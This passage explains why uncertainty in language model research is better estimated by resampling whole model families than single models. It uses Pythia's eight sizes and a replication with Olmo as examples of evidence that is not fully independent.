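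Once researchers know which family each model belongs to, they can calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models. A ladder that holds across all eight sizes of Pythia is much weaker evidence than eight independent successes. Repeating the result with Olmo would add evidence from a second family, though the two families aren't fully independent because both were trained largely on public text.
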